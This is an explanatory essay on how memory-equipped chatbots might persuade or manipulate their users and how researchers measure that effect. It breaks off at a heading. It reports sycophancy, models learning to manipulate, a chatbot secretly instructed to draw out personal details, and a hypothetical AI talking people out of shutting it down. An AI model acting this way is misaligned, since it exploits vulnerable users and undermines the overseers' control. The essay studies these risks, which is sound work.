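# How persuasive language models are to people they know, and whether those people can resist

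## What it means for a chatbot to persuade someone it knows

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, want or do by communicating with them. Most research on it concerns chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and in most experiments the chatbot talks with a stranger for a few minutes. But many people use the same assistant every day, and the service may store details from earlier conversations and supply them to the model in later ones. Here, a chatbot "knows" someone when it has access to details from their earlier conversations in this way. Researchers don't yet know how much this adds to a chatbot's influence, or whether users can resist that influence.

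In a hypothetical case, a woman has told her assistant over two months that she sleeps four hours a night, that she owes money on two credit cards, and that she and her partner can barely speak to each other. At one in the morning, she asks whether to borrow £3,000 for the deposit on a flat of her own. The company that runs the assistant earns a fee whenever a user takes a loan from a particular lender. At 20% interest over five years, that loan would cost her about £79 a month, or roughly £4,770 in all.

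The assistant could set out both figures, mention that other lenders may charge less, and suggest that she think about it again in daylight. Or it could make a pitch, perhaps without saying anything false, by telling her that she has not slept properly for weeks, that the quarrels at home are part of the reason, and that for £79 a month she could be out by the weekend.

### How a model learns to please

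A language model produces text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of what came before. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) gives the usual account of how such models are trained. The model first learns to predict the next word in very large collections of human writing, and learns many facts in the process. Developers then use human feedback to tune it into a helpful conversation partner. Commonly, people read two replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. Developers train another model to predict those preferences, then adjust the language model until its replies score well.

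Developers may tell the raters to reward accuracy, but the ratings record approval at the moment of reading, not whether the advice helped anyone a month later. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, warns that this sort of tuning can lead a model to project false confidence and hand out positive feedback. The resulting habit is usually called sycophancy, which *AI Deception* (2023) describes as telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true.

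So the fee may not even be necessary. If the woman's messages already lean towards leaving, a sycophantic model will tend to give her reasons to leave. This is a kind of influence, but it mostly strengthens a view she already held, and an onlooker could easily make the mistake of thinking the assistant had talked her into it.

### Where persuasion stops and manipulation starts

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication, including by giving reasons the person can inspect. Manipulation means influencing people by deceiving them, hiding the purpose of the influence or exploiting a weakness, rather than by offering reasons. Researchers differ on how the two concepts relate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as one harmful kind of persuasion, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader.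 But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) keeps them separate, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats them as overlapping. This difference matters less than the harder problem of finding a test that can tell persuasion from manipulation in actual sentences, such as those in the pitch. Philosophers have not agreed on one.

Perhaps the most influential test of manipulation is whether the influence is hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of, a definition discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). By this definition the reply is manipulative, because the woman does not know about the fee. But if a line under the reply disclosed the fee, the appeal to her exhaustion would work much as before. *Ethics of generative AI and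 manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives examples of manipulation that is not hidden: an estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies and the buyers know exactly why, or a subscription service makes cancelling so tiresome that customers give up. Klenk also objects to the test on moral grounds, because if exposing manipulation is enough to end it, the work of ending it falls on the victim.

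Other philosophers ask whether the influence bypasses reason. The line about her sleep seems to, because it plays on how she feels at one in the morning. But her insomnia is also relevant to where she should live, and a friend who left it out would be giving worse advice. El-Sayed and colleagues give two examples that involve the same sort of personal information. They argue that giving someone with a history of burnout reasons to take a break from work is part of rational persuasion, while knowing that a person is prone to anxiety makes fearmongering more likely to succeed.

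On a third family of views, manipulation is trickery, meaning that the influencer intends to cause a false belief or an emotion that does not fit the situation. A lender's lie counts as manipulation under this definition. The definition fits less well when a reply quotes £79 and omits £4,770 but nobody decided to leave the figure out, and it is disputed whether a language model can intend anything. It also excludes plain pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who remains unconvinced about a drug but takes it because refusing would upset the doctor. An assistant that told the woman how much it would worry if she stayed would be doing something similar.

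Klenk and Tarsney each propose a test for manipulation that does not depend on intentions. Under Klenk's test, a system manipulates someone if it aims at an effect and its choice of means is not explained by the aim of revealing reasons to that person. Under Tarsney's, a statement is manipulative if it leads people away from choices they would endorse with all the relevant information and adequate time to think. The two tests can give different results for the loan. Suppose the woman would have taken it anyway after seeing the full cost and having time to think it over. Then the pitch did not manipulate her by Tarsney's test, but it did by Klenk's if her insomnia came up only because mentioning such things gets more loans signed.

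Tarsney's test has a practical advantage because an experimenter could approximate it by giving people the missing facts and a few days to think. Klenk's test requires knowing how the system came to produce the sentence, because the wording alone seldom reveals manipulation. Some philosophers have given up on defining manipulation and treat it as a cluster of features that come in degrees.

El-Sayed and colleagues define persuasion and manipulation but concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise and also shames the client's body. Experiments face the same difficulty. Akbulut and colleagues count manipulative cues in a model's replies and separately measure changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour. They call these changes "persuasive efficacy" because they may result from both persuasive and manipulative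 cues. Even a carefully measured average shift in attitude therefore doesn't show which kind of influence produced it.

### Whose goal the persuasion serves

The loan fee is one of several reasons an assistant might favour an answer. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) singles out manipulation that benefits the AI, its designers or a third party. The company behind an assistant wants people to keep using and paying for it, and may take a cut of what they buy, while an advertiser wants the sale. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an interview for Conversations with Tyler, the head of OpenAI told the economist Tyler Cowen that it would probably be acceptable for ChatGPT to recommend the best hotel it could find if it took the same commission from any of them, but that accepting payment to rank a worse hotel above a better one would probably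 be "catastrophic" for users' relationship with it. The woman's assistant is uncomfortably close to the hotel ranking Altman rejects, because its owner earns money from only one lender.

Campaigns and fraudsters use the same technology without an ongoing relationship with the person they target. Klenk describes a fraudster who generates a message that seems to come from a child in distress. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that a few campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections used chatbots to canvass voters by text. These persuaders usually can't draw on two months of what a person has confided, unless they get that information from somewhere else.

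The goal may also be the user's own. El-Sayed and colleagues note that persuasion is in wide demand in coaching and weight management, where people submit to it willingly. In a better week, the woman might have asked her assistant to talk her out of any new borrowing, and it would then be serving one of her wishes against another. Even so, a good goal does not make every method acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has decided to leave an abusive partner, is tempted to go back, and stays away because a friend manipulates her. The friend seems justified on balance, but it would have been better to help her some other way.

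Lastly, a model may acquire a goal in training, or a tendency that works like one. If replies that bring up a user's troubles earn higher ratings or more sales, training on those results will produce more such replies, whether or not the company wanted them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) concludes that, without an agreed definition of manipulation and a reliable way to measure it, nobody can rule out that systems will learn to manipulate people this way. Tarsney also reports a larger fear, that AI systems with their own aims might dissuade people from shutting them down at a crucial moment.

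### Five ways a relationship could add influence

A chatbot can argue, flatter and mislead even when it has no history with the user. Such a history could increase its influence in at least five ways.

1. Better-chosen arguments. The assistant can lead with the debt because it has a record of the debt. El-Sayed and colleagues cite studies of computer-tailored nutrition advice, which suggest that fitting a message to a person's habits and beliefs makes it feel relevant and holds attention.
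2. Better timing. The argument stays the same but arrives after a quarrel, or late at night, when the person is least inclined to examine it.
3. Trust, in the sense of a willingness to depend on another party despite the risk. People who trust a source check it less. Tarsney admits to following navigation apps so blindly that they could route the car past particular billboards.
4. Emotional attachment. A client can trust an accountant without caring about the accountant's feelings. Attachment gives the user something to lose by refusing, and the threat of withdrawing friendship is a familiar way of getting one's way among humans. The talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* accordingly lists relationship-seeking as a capability distinct from persuasion and from deception.
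5. More hours of contact. Long use gives more occasions to try, and El-Sayed and colleagues suggest that influence can then proceed in increments too small to notice. Nagging works on this principle and needs neither a user profile nor affection.

Each of these routes is a separate hypothesis and needs its own test. To test the choice of arguments, an experimenter can give the model personal details about the people in one group and withhold them in another. To test timing, the experimenter must send the same message at different hours. To test attachment, the experimenter must vary the model's warmth while keeping its arguments the same. Comparing long-standing users with new ones cannot separate the routes, because several may strengthen together over time and because people who keep using an assistant are not a random sample of those who tried it.

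Familiarity may also reduce a chatbot's influence. After two years, a user may have learned her assistant's habits and started to discount its enthusiasm. A model tuned to please may also give in to a familiar user when it might have kept arguing with a stranger.

### The forecast of superhuman persuasion, and the doubters

On 25 October 2023 Altman predicted on X that AI would achieve "superhuman persuasion" long before its general intelligence surpassed that of humans, and that this could have "some very strange outcomes". Fox News (2023) noted that he did not elaborate on those outcomes. Two years later The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) said he had been right and pointed to the danger of chatbots that sell "understanding". Elon Musk, whose company makes the chatbot Grok, wrote on 19 October 2026 that many people, possibly including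 himself, would be "one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences". "One-shotted" is gaming slang for being killed by a single hit. Musk did not define the term or give an example, according to EconoTimes' *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026).

Musk's phrase suggests one overwhelming message. In the 2025 interview, Altman described a slower process, closer to the woman's situation, in which the whole world talks to one model that keeps learning from it, and the model "subtly convinces you of something" without anyone intending it. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade. Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

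That reply reflects a broader view that people are not gullible. On this view, they compare what they hear with what they already believe, consider what the speaker stands to gain, and mostly keep their existing views. Simon thinks persuasiveness is the easy part, and that most attempts will fail at getting someone's attention and then changing a view they already hold. Tadepalli argues that AI systems can win the debate but cannot make anyone listen to it. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, accepts the laboratory result in that title but still places AI's broader persuasive ability, including relationship-building and deception, somewhere between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional.

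These doubts apply only partly to a familiar assistant. Tadepalli is writing about politics and social media, where the persuader has to win over people who never asked to hear from it. The woman asked to hear from the assistant, so it already has her attention and probably a good deal of her trust, which largely removes the obstacle that Simon and Tadepalli stress most. But her settled views are still hard to change. She holds her opinion of her partner more firmly than a casual opinion about some policy, the debt would be hers, and she can still call her sister before signing anything.

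## Finding out what the system knows about a user and how it uses it

The late-night loan pitch depends on the assistant having information about the woman's sleep, debts and quarrels when she asks about money. The model doesn't retain this information between conversations, so the service has to supply it.

Suppose that in early March she writes, "I'm on four hours' sleep again, can you shorten this email?" The model shortens the email, and the service saves the note "User sleeps about four hours a night." That overstates what she said, since "again" might mean twice that week. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, revised in October 2026, ChatGPT keeps some details as separate "saved memories" and also draws on old chats directly. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves notes by topic during the conversation,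 while an older version wrote one summary of a user's chats and updated it every 24 hours.

Eight weeks later she asks about borrowing £3,000, and software searches the saved material for anything relevant. A common method turns each note and the new message into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and picks the closest matches. This will probably bring up her credit cards but may miss the note about her sleep, because sleep has little to do with loans. The software may still find that note if it also fetches a general summary of her, or if its designers set it to look for signs of how she is feeling.

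The service then adds the selected notes to the text the model reads, along with the company's standing instructions and her new message. The model continues that text, so a reply that follows "owes money on two credit cards" will differ from one that follows no notes. The notes don't change the model itself, which also serves everyone else. Anyone who could read the whole text would therefore see every personal detail the service had supplied for that reply, but users normally see only parts of it.

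### Stated, inferred and linked information

The notes can contain things the woman said, conclusions software drew from them, and things she never typed into the chat. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) uses "memory" only for stored facts that come from a user's own messages and calls the further conclusions "inferences". In the paper's example, Alice asks a chatbot to help her write to her manager to request sick leave. She hasn't described her health, her role at work or how she gets on with the manager, but a model can make a fair guess at all three.

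Linked accounts add material that the user may have forgotten. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), a Google vice president, describes queuing at a tyre shop and asking Gemini, Google's assistant, for the right tyre size. Gemini also suggested all-weather tyres because it had found the family's road trips to Oklahoma in Google Photos, and it read the number plate from a picture. Woodward adds that Gemini might wrongly infer from hundreds of photos of a man at a golf course that he loves golf, when he is there because he loves his son.

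### How much ordinary writing gives away

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to language models' ability to infer personal details from what people write. The researchers gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including age, sex, income, occupation and location. The most accurate model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and its top three guesses included the correct answer about 95% of the time. One user had complained about an intersection where drivers wait to make a "hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that the user lived in Melbourne, where the manoeuvre is common.

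The study counted an answer as right if it matched the label the researchers had assigned after reading the profile, sometimes with the help of a search engine. They also took comments from forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. The 85% is therefore how often models agreed with careful human readers on text likely to be revealing, and the models did the work at about a hundredth of the cost. Standard anonymisation tools did not prevent this, because they left in regional slang and passing references. In a simulation, the researchers also gave a friendly chatbot a hidden instruction to steer the conversation towards questions whose answers would reveal personal details.

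Monteiro and colleagues built software that draws conclusions about people from their chatbot conversations, and tested it on the exported chat histories of eighteen regular ChatGPT users. Each user rated about twelve conclusions about themselves. Of the 215 conclusions, users rated 77% as accurate, 7% as neither accurate nor inaccurate, and about one in six as inaccurate. Participants picked half of the conclusions because they stood out, and the software picked the other half because they looked sensitive, so 77% is not an accuracy rate for everything a model might conclude. People also tend to recognise themselves in vague descriptions of character, so a conclusion like "perseveres under strain" is easier to get right than a specific fact like a salary.

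The mistakes were fairly mundane. One participant had pasted in a job advert, and the software mistook a detail in it for a fact about the participant. It gave another somebody else's name, and it treated a single request from a third as a habit. The study shows what someone could conclude from a ChatGPT history in 2026, but not which conclusions ChatGPT itself draws or keeps.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users see and delete

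ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, and a list of sources may appear under a reply. OpenAI acknowledges that the summary is incomplete and that the list may not show every factor behind the reply. This is a serious gap for judging influence, because ChatGPT can use the woman's exhaustion in a reply without mentioning it.

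Claude's memory is on by default for personal accounts, and users can open, edit or delete each topic it has saved. On paid plans Claude can also search old chats, so its replies may use information that isn't in the topic list, but the conversation shows when it searches. By default Claude does not save sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics, and it never saves some things, including criminal history and financial account numbers. With those defaults, the woman's insomnia should stay out of its memory. Her partner probably would not, because Anthropic lists the people in a user's life among the ordinary things Claude remembers, and debt is not among its examples of a sensitive subject.

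Gemini connects to Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube and saved activity from Search and Maps, but only after the user turns the connection on. Google says this gives Gemini "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world". Users can switch the feature off for one chat, or ask Gemini to redo a reply without personalisation. According to Woodward, Gemini is meant to avoid making unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health.

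In all three products, removing information can take more than one step. If the woman deletes the chat in which she mentioned her credit cards, ChatGPT or Claude can still have a separate memory of them. In Gemini, she would have to delete the chats and also disconnect the app that holds the information, or the model could find it again. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" button makes the model mention a subject less often but does not delete the original source.

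### Whether conversations inform advertising

OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026, for users of its Free and Go plans. The current conversation helps determine which ad appears below a reply. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that past chats and memory can also help determine it if the user has personalised ads turned on. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a rollout in which OpenAI asks users to opt in before this starts. Personalised ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. OpenAI says that advertisers never see chats or memories, and that ads run on separate systems and do not influence the model's answers.

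If that is accurate, ChatGPT would not write the pitch to the woman on a lender's behalf. She might still see a lender's ad below a balanced answer, and her earlier conversations might have helped to select it. OpenAI accepts some financial advertisers. It keeps ads away from sensitive topics and lists health, mental health and politics among them, but not debt.

In October 2026, Google made an exception to its years-old promise not to use Gmail or Photos for advertising. Sood (2026), in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos*, reports that the new privacy policy still rules this out by default but allows it once a person has connected those apps to certain Google services. Osmundson (2026), in *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads*, says the change affects ads in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Shah (2026), in *Don't want Google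 using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?*, notes that users can opt out, but Sood warns that data saved earlier may remain in their search history. Anthropic's help page on memory does not mention advertising.

Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues were more comfortable with the chatbot company using the conclusions to improve conversations (an average of 3.75 on a five-point scale) than with advertisers using them to target ads (2.58).

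### Two systems that use a person's record for persuasion

None of these companies describes its memory as a tool for persuasion. Two research teams have built systems that use a person's history to persuade that person, and their designs show which records would matter.

*Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses data from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit any comment that changes their mind. For each post, the system forms a question about the poster, such as whether they put individual choice above collective benefit, and uses it to find relevant items among their older posts. It then writes a short user profile from those items. A second model reads the profile and predicts whether a given comment changed the poster's mind. The changes of mind were real, but the system only predicted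 the effects of arguments that other Reddit users had already written and did not persuade anyone itself. The obvious commercial use would be to draft several messages and send the one predicted to be most persuasive.

When a large Llama model made the predictions, the profiles raised the F1 score from 33% to 47%. F1 is high only when a model finds most of the successful comments and wrongly flags few others. A second measure, which does not depend on how readily the model answers "yes", improved much less. Given one comment that worked and one that didn't, the model ranked the successful one higher 65% of the time without a profile and 68% with it. Guessing would score 50%. With GPT-4o mini, adding profiles lowered this second score slightly.

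More information often made the predictions worse. The Llama model's F1 score fell from 37% when it read an author's latest 10 posts and comments to 26% when it read the latest 500, below its score with no history. For two of the three models tested, a profile of demographic facts gave worse predictions than no profile. The old posts that helped most also varied by model, and any two models had only about one of their top five in common. This suggests that a profile that helps one model is partly fitted to that model, so it isn't a reliable portrait of the person.

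Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT*, a paper from November 2026, designed a seller of motor insurance that meets the same customer every year. After each conversation it saves four records:

- a summary of what happened and whether the customer bought
- an estimate of the customer's state, including trust, sensitivity to price and readiness to decide
- a score for each persuasive strategy, such as logical argument or emotional appeal, which rises when the customer seems to be moving towards a purchase
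- the haggling, from the opening price and the discounts requested to the concessions that worked

The system updates its estimate of trust gradually, by taking a weighted average of the old estimate and the latest signal. If the old estimate had a weight of 0.9, one very warm exchange would move trust from 0.50 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. A separate library holds notes on which replies worked with this customer and why. Before each new reply, the software retrieves the relevant records and the eight most similar notes and adds them to the prompt. The model needs no retraining, so a company with an ordinary chatbot and a sales log could build something similar.

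The researchers tested MERIT on 60 simulated customers, created by combining personality types, traits and income levels. Language models played the customers through renewals from 2015 to 2025, with some lines written by people. A model then scored the seller's replies for persuasive appeal from 1 to 5. With the stronger of the two models tested, the score was 3.52 without any memory and 4.74 with MERIT, but a much simpler method that keeps a running summary of past conversations scored 4.68. Human judges, who assessed a weaker model, thought MERIT did more than the running summary to advance the sale in 51 of 75 comparisons and less in 15. Gemini 2.5 Pro both played the customers and scored the replies, so high scores may partly reflect Gemini's biases.

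In years when a simulated customer went through a major or adverse event, such as an accident or losing a job, the strategy scores moved slightly towards emotional appeals and away from logical argument. This bears on manipulation, and it happened without anyone having to decide that distressed customers should get less logical argument. It would take experiments with people to find out whether any of this would make real customers more likely to buy.

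### What five messages reveal

Most users never set out to describe themselves to an assistant. A different, hypothetical user sends the following five messages over a month. The likelihoods are rough judgements.

| Message | What she states | What a model could infer | How a wrong guess could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Make this email to my manager less snappy. I've covered three Saturdays this month." | She has a manager and has covered three Saturdays. | She works shifts (likely). She dislikes her job (weak). | "Since you're so unhappy at work" irritates someone who was only cross about the rota. |
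| "Dinner for two, 20 minutes, no oven." | She wants a quick meal for two, cooked without an oven. | She lives with someone (likely). That person is her partner (uncertain). | An argument about "the two of you" misses a mother whose main concern is her son's school. |
| "Do one-bed flats near the tram in Nottingham usually come furnished?" | Nothing about herself. | She lives in Nottingham or may move there (likely). She is leaving the person she cooks for (a guess). | The flat is for her brother, and the assistant has just brought up a break-up. |
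| "Summarise this leaflet on looking after someone with dementia." | Nothing about herself. | A relative is ill (possible). She works in care (possible, and more so after the Saturdays). | Sympathy about her mother's illness goes to a care worker preparing for a shift. |
| "How does a balance transfer card work?" | Nothing about herself. | She has credit card debt (likely). She is struggling to repay it (weak). | An urgent tone puts off a careful person who is comparing interest rates. |

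Together, the messages suggest a care worker with money trouble who is about to leave her partner. A model could write a moving appeal based on that description, which may be wrong. If each of the three conclusions had a 70% chance of being right and they were independent, all three would be right only about a third of the time. In practice the clues overlap, but a description built from guesses still tends to sound more certain than it is.

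Wrong guesses also differ in their consequences. She will hardly notice if the assistant wrongly assumes she is short of money and puts the cheaper option first without saying why, but if it mentions a break-up that never happened, she will notice at once and may start to wonder what else it has assumed. Monteiro and colleagues found that users felt this kind of discomfort when they did not recognise themselves in a conclusion, though the study measured comfort, not persuasion. The assistant can also avoid the risk by asking, "Is the flat for you?" Her answer turns a guess into a stated fact, which is what made the steering chatbot effective in the simulation by Staab and colleagues.

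### Questions for a provider

Someone assessing one of these products can learn some of this from its settings pages. The rest has to come from the company, and these questions should get most of it.

- Which sources can reach the text that the model reads, and which of them are on by default?
- Does the service store conclusions about users as well as facts they stated? If so, can users see each conclusion together with the messages behind it?
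- For a sample of replies, will the company show an assessor the complete text that the model received?
- After a user deletes a chat, deletes a memory or disconnects an app, what remains, where, and for how long?
- Does the service record which replies led a user to buy something, agree or keep talking? Does it use those records to choose later replies or to train the model?
- Can an advertiser's payment or a commission affect the reply itself, and what test has the company run to check? One such test would send identical questions with and without a paying advertiser and compare the answers.
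- Can an assessor get the same reply with and without personal information? ChatGPT's unpersonalised temporary chats and Gemini's option to try again without personalisation already allow a crude version of this comparison, and a proper one would repeat it many times, because a model's replies vary even when nothing else has changed.

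## Measuring how far a conversation changes a person's mind

An assessor can learn from a provider's answers what the model knew about a user, but not whether its replies changed the user's mind. If the woman takes the £3,000 loan after the pitch, the pitch may have persuaded her, or she may have decided weeks earlier. Nobody can observe what she would have done without the conversation, so researchers compare groups instead. They randomly assign some people to have the persuasive conversation and compare them with others who don't have it. This estimates the average effect of the conversation, but not its effect on any one person.

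### Choosing what to measure

In the woman's case, researchers could measure a belief (the loan is a good idea), an intention (she will probably apply) or a behaviour (she signs). Most experiments ask about beliefs because the questions take seconds to answer and can detect small shifts. Tests of behaviour are harder to arrange. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) counted a petition signature only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), shoppers chose a book and then decided whether to keep it or take $1 in cash.

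Measuring changes in belief would be enough to compare messages if the messages that changed beliefs most also changed behaviour most. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) draws on 317 studies and concludes that the relative effectiveness of messages is very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues found no such pattern in the petition experiments. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across eight persuasion strategies in a second experiment, it was 0.18. With so few points, these correlations are imprecise and don't rule out a moderate link. Still, one of the best strategies for raising support was the worst of the eight at getting signatures.

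### Measuring the starting point and assigning people to groups

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had participants rate from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with three statements about an issue, before and after the conversation. Three statements give a steadier score than one. However, the first round of ratings reveals the subject of the study and may make people want to look consistent later.

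The scale also needs room for movement. A person who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points, however good the argument is. For this reason, the researchers picked issues with moderate public support for one set of conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report that AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people with fairly low initial agreement and 3.7 points among those with fairly high initial agreement, a difference that may reflect this limit. A familiar assistant that mostly strengthens its user's existing views would be especially hard to assess on such a scale, because a move from 92 to 97 adds little to an average even if it gets the person to act.

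Asking people afterwards how much they changed is simpler than also measuring their views beforehand, but it is unreliable. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) cites a 2017 poll in which 29% of Alabama voters said that allegations of sexual misconduct against the Senate candidate Roy Moore made them more likely to support him. They probably meant that they supported him anyway. When Graham and Coppock checked such answers against randomised experiments, the answers were wrong about the direction of change in 12 of 20 comparisons, a count that their later *Errata* left unchanged. Asking people what they would have thought without the information gave the wrong direction in 3 of 20, though this method still relies on people guessing correctly about themselves.

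In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian participants had four weekly conversations with a chatbot and reported after each one how much the chatbot had changed their views. These self-reports show how influenced people felt, which may differ from how much their views changed.

Researchers then assign participants to groups at random, which should roughly balance the groups on age, politics, loneliness and everything else about the participants. If people chose their own group, those already curious about a cause would tend to choose the conversation about it. Small differences between the groups' starting scores will appear by chance, but large ones are a warning that something has gone wrong.

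### The conversation and its control

The comparison group usually talks with a chatbot too, but about an unrelated topic. If its members did nothing, the two groups would also differ in how long they had spent typing, how tired they were and how they felt about chatbots. This active control removes those differences, provided the topic is in fact unrelated. In the petition experiments, the control conversations covered fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners. A chat about recycling might conceivably make people more willing to sign a petition about protecting trees, which would make the measured effect too small.

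Even with an active control, people may guess the purpose of the study and answer to please the researchers. Only people in the persuasion group can tell which way the chatbot is pushing, so a wish to please would inflate the effect. The evidence on this is fairly reassuring. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson with over 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not alter the effects. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 American elections, 73% of participants correctly named effects on political attitudes as one aim of the study. The researchers also identified the 28% who falsely said they had voted and so were evidently willing to give a flattering answer. The measured effects were nearly identical for them and for those who reported accurately.

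Neither test used a chatbot that the participants already knew. A long-time user might want to please the assistant as well as the researchers, and no one has shown how much that would distort the results.

Researchers also pay participants for their attention. In the study of expert persuaders, conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Participants in the *Levers* experiments could stop after two exchanges and keep their fee, but they averaged seven, so the fee alone does not explain why they kept talking. Payment is a bigger problem for predicting what a political campaign could achieve than for judging a personal assistant, because people already talk to their assistants without being paid.

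### Measuring again, and returning months later

Participants then answer the original questions again, but some have left by then. Suppose 1,000 people start a persuasive conversation. Of these, 900 finish and move 8 points towards the chatbot's position, while 100 leave in annoyance after moving 10 points away. The true average shift is 6.2 points towards the chatbot's position, but the researchers measure 8 because the people who left didn't answer the questions again.

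A dropout rate that differs between groups is the usual sign that dropout may have biased the results. In the four experiments on expert persuaders, between 3.5% and 5.0% of people left after being matched with a partner, and the rate differed by group in two of the four. The researchers recalculated the results under the most and least favourable assumptions about who was missing, a method known as Lee bounds, and AI was still more persuasive. *Levers* used each missing person's starting score as their final score, which assumes that the conversation didn't change their mind, and its main results held.

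Dropout is a bigger problem in longer studies. Carrillo and colleagues invited 2,545 people, and 814 completed all four weekly conversations. Some of the others may never have started, but those who stayed are unlikely to be typical.

A follow-up survey tests whether a change lasts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues got new ratings from 2,782 of the 4,055 people in their three attitude experiments, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. They recalculated the immediate effect using only the people who returned, so that dropout would not be mistaken for fading. Part of the effect remained, which is hard to explain as inattention or a wish to please. Follow-ups need more participants than the original survey suggests, because a faded effect is harder to detect and some people will not return.

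### From group averages to an effect

The persuasive effect is the change in the persuasion group minus the change in the control group:

**effect = (after − before, persuasion group) − (after − before, control group)**

Each term is a group average. Many researchers instead compare the final scores and adjust statistically for the starting scores. With random assignment, this estimates the same effect, usually more precisely.

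What personalisation adds is the effect of a chatbot with information about the user minus the effect of a generic one:

**added effect = (personalised − control) − (generic − control) = personalised − generic**

Here each word stands for the average change in that group. In an invented experiment, the control group moves by +1 point, the generic group by +9 and the personalised group by +10. Subtracting the control group's change gives an effect of 8 points for the generic chatbot and 9 for the personalised one, so personalisation adds 1 point.

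Nearly all of the personalised chatbot's 9-point effect in this experiment would have happened without the personal information, so a headline that reported only the 9 points would be accurate but misleading. Only a direct comparison of the personalised and generic chatbots can show whether personalisation works, and the control group cancels out of that comparison. It is not enough that the personalised effect is statistically significant while the generic one narrowly misses significance.

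### How many people an experiment needs

A 1-point difference is easy to miss because people vary so much. A standard formula gives the number needed in each group:

**n per group ≈ 2 × 7.84 × variance ÷ difference²**

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the variance is 400. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the risk of detecting a difference when none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does exist.

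| True difference between two groups | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 8 points | about 100 |
| 3 points | about 700 |
| 1 point | about 6,300 |

In the invented example, an experiment with 100 people per group could therefore detect the generic chatbot's 8-point effect but would have almost no chance of detecting what personalisation adds. Hackenburg and colleagues' *Levers* experiments, with 76,977 people, were large enough to detect an average gain of under half a point from personalisation. Adjusting for starting scores also makes small effects easier to detect, because it removes some of the variance.

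Many chatbot studies are far smaller. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) had 47 people at follow-up. Its sample-size calculation assumed an effect of half a standard deviation, which would be 10 points if the standard deviation were 20. The study compared people with themselves, which requires fewer participants than comparing separate groups, but a sample sized to detect a shift that large provides little evidence about small ones.

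Small studies of the same small effect will also contradict one another. Suppose personalisation really adds 1 point and many teams test it with 100 people per group. By chance, 95% of their estimates would fall between about −4.5 and +6.5 points, and more than a third would suggest that personalisation makes a chatbot less persuasive. An estimate would have to be more than about 5.5 points from zero to be statistically significant, so any team that reported a significant benefit would overstate it at least fivefold. If journals prefer significant results, readers will see these overestimates. An assessor should check whether the margins of error of two such studies overlap before looking for a psychological reason why they disagree.

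### Why a persuasive rating is not a change of mind

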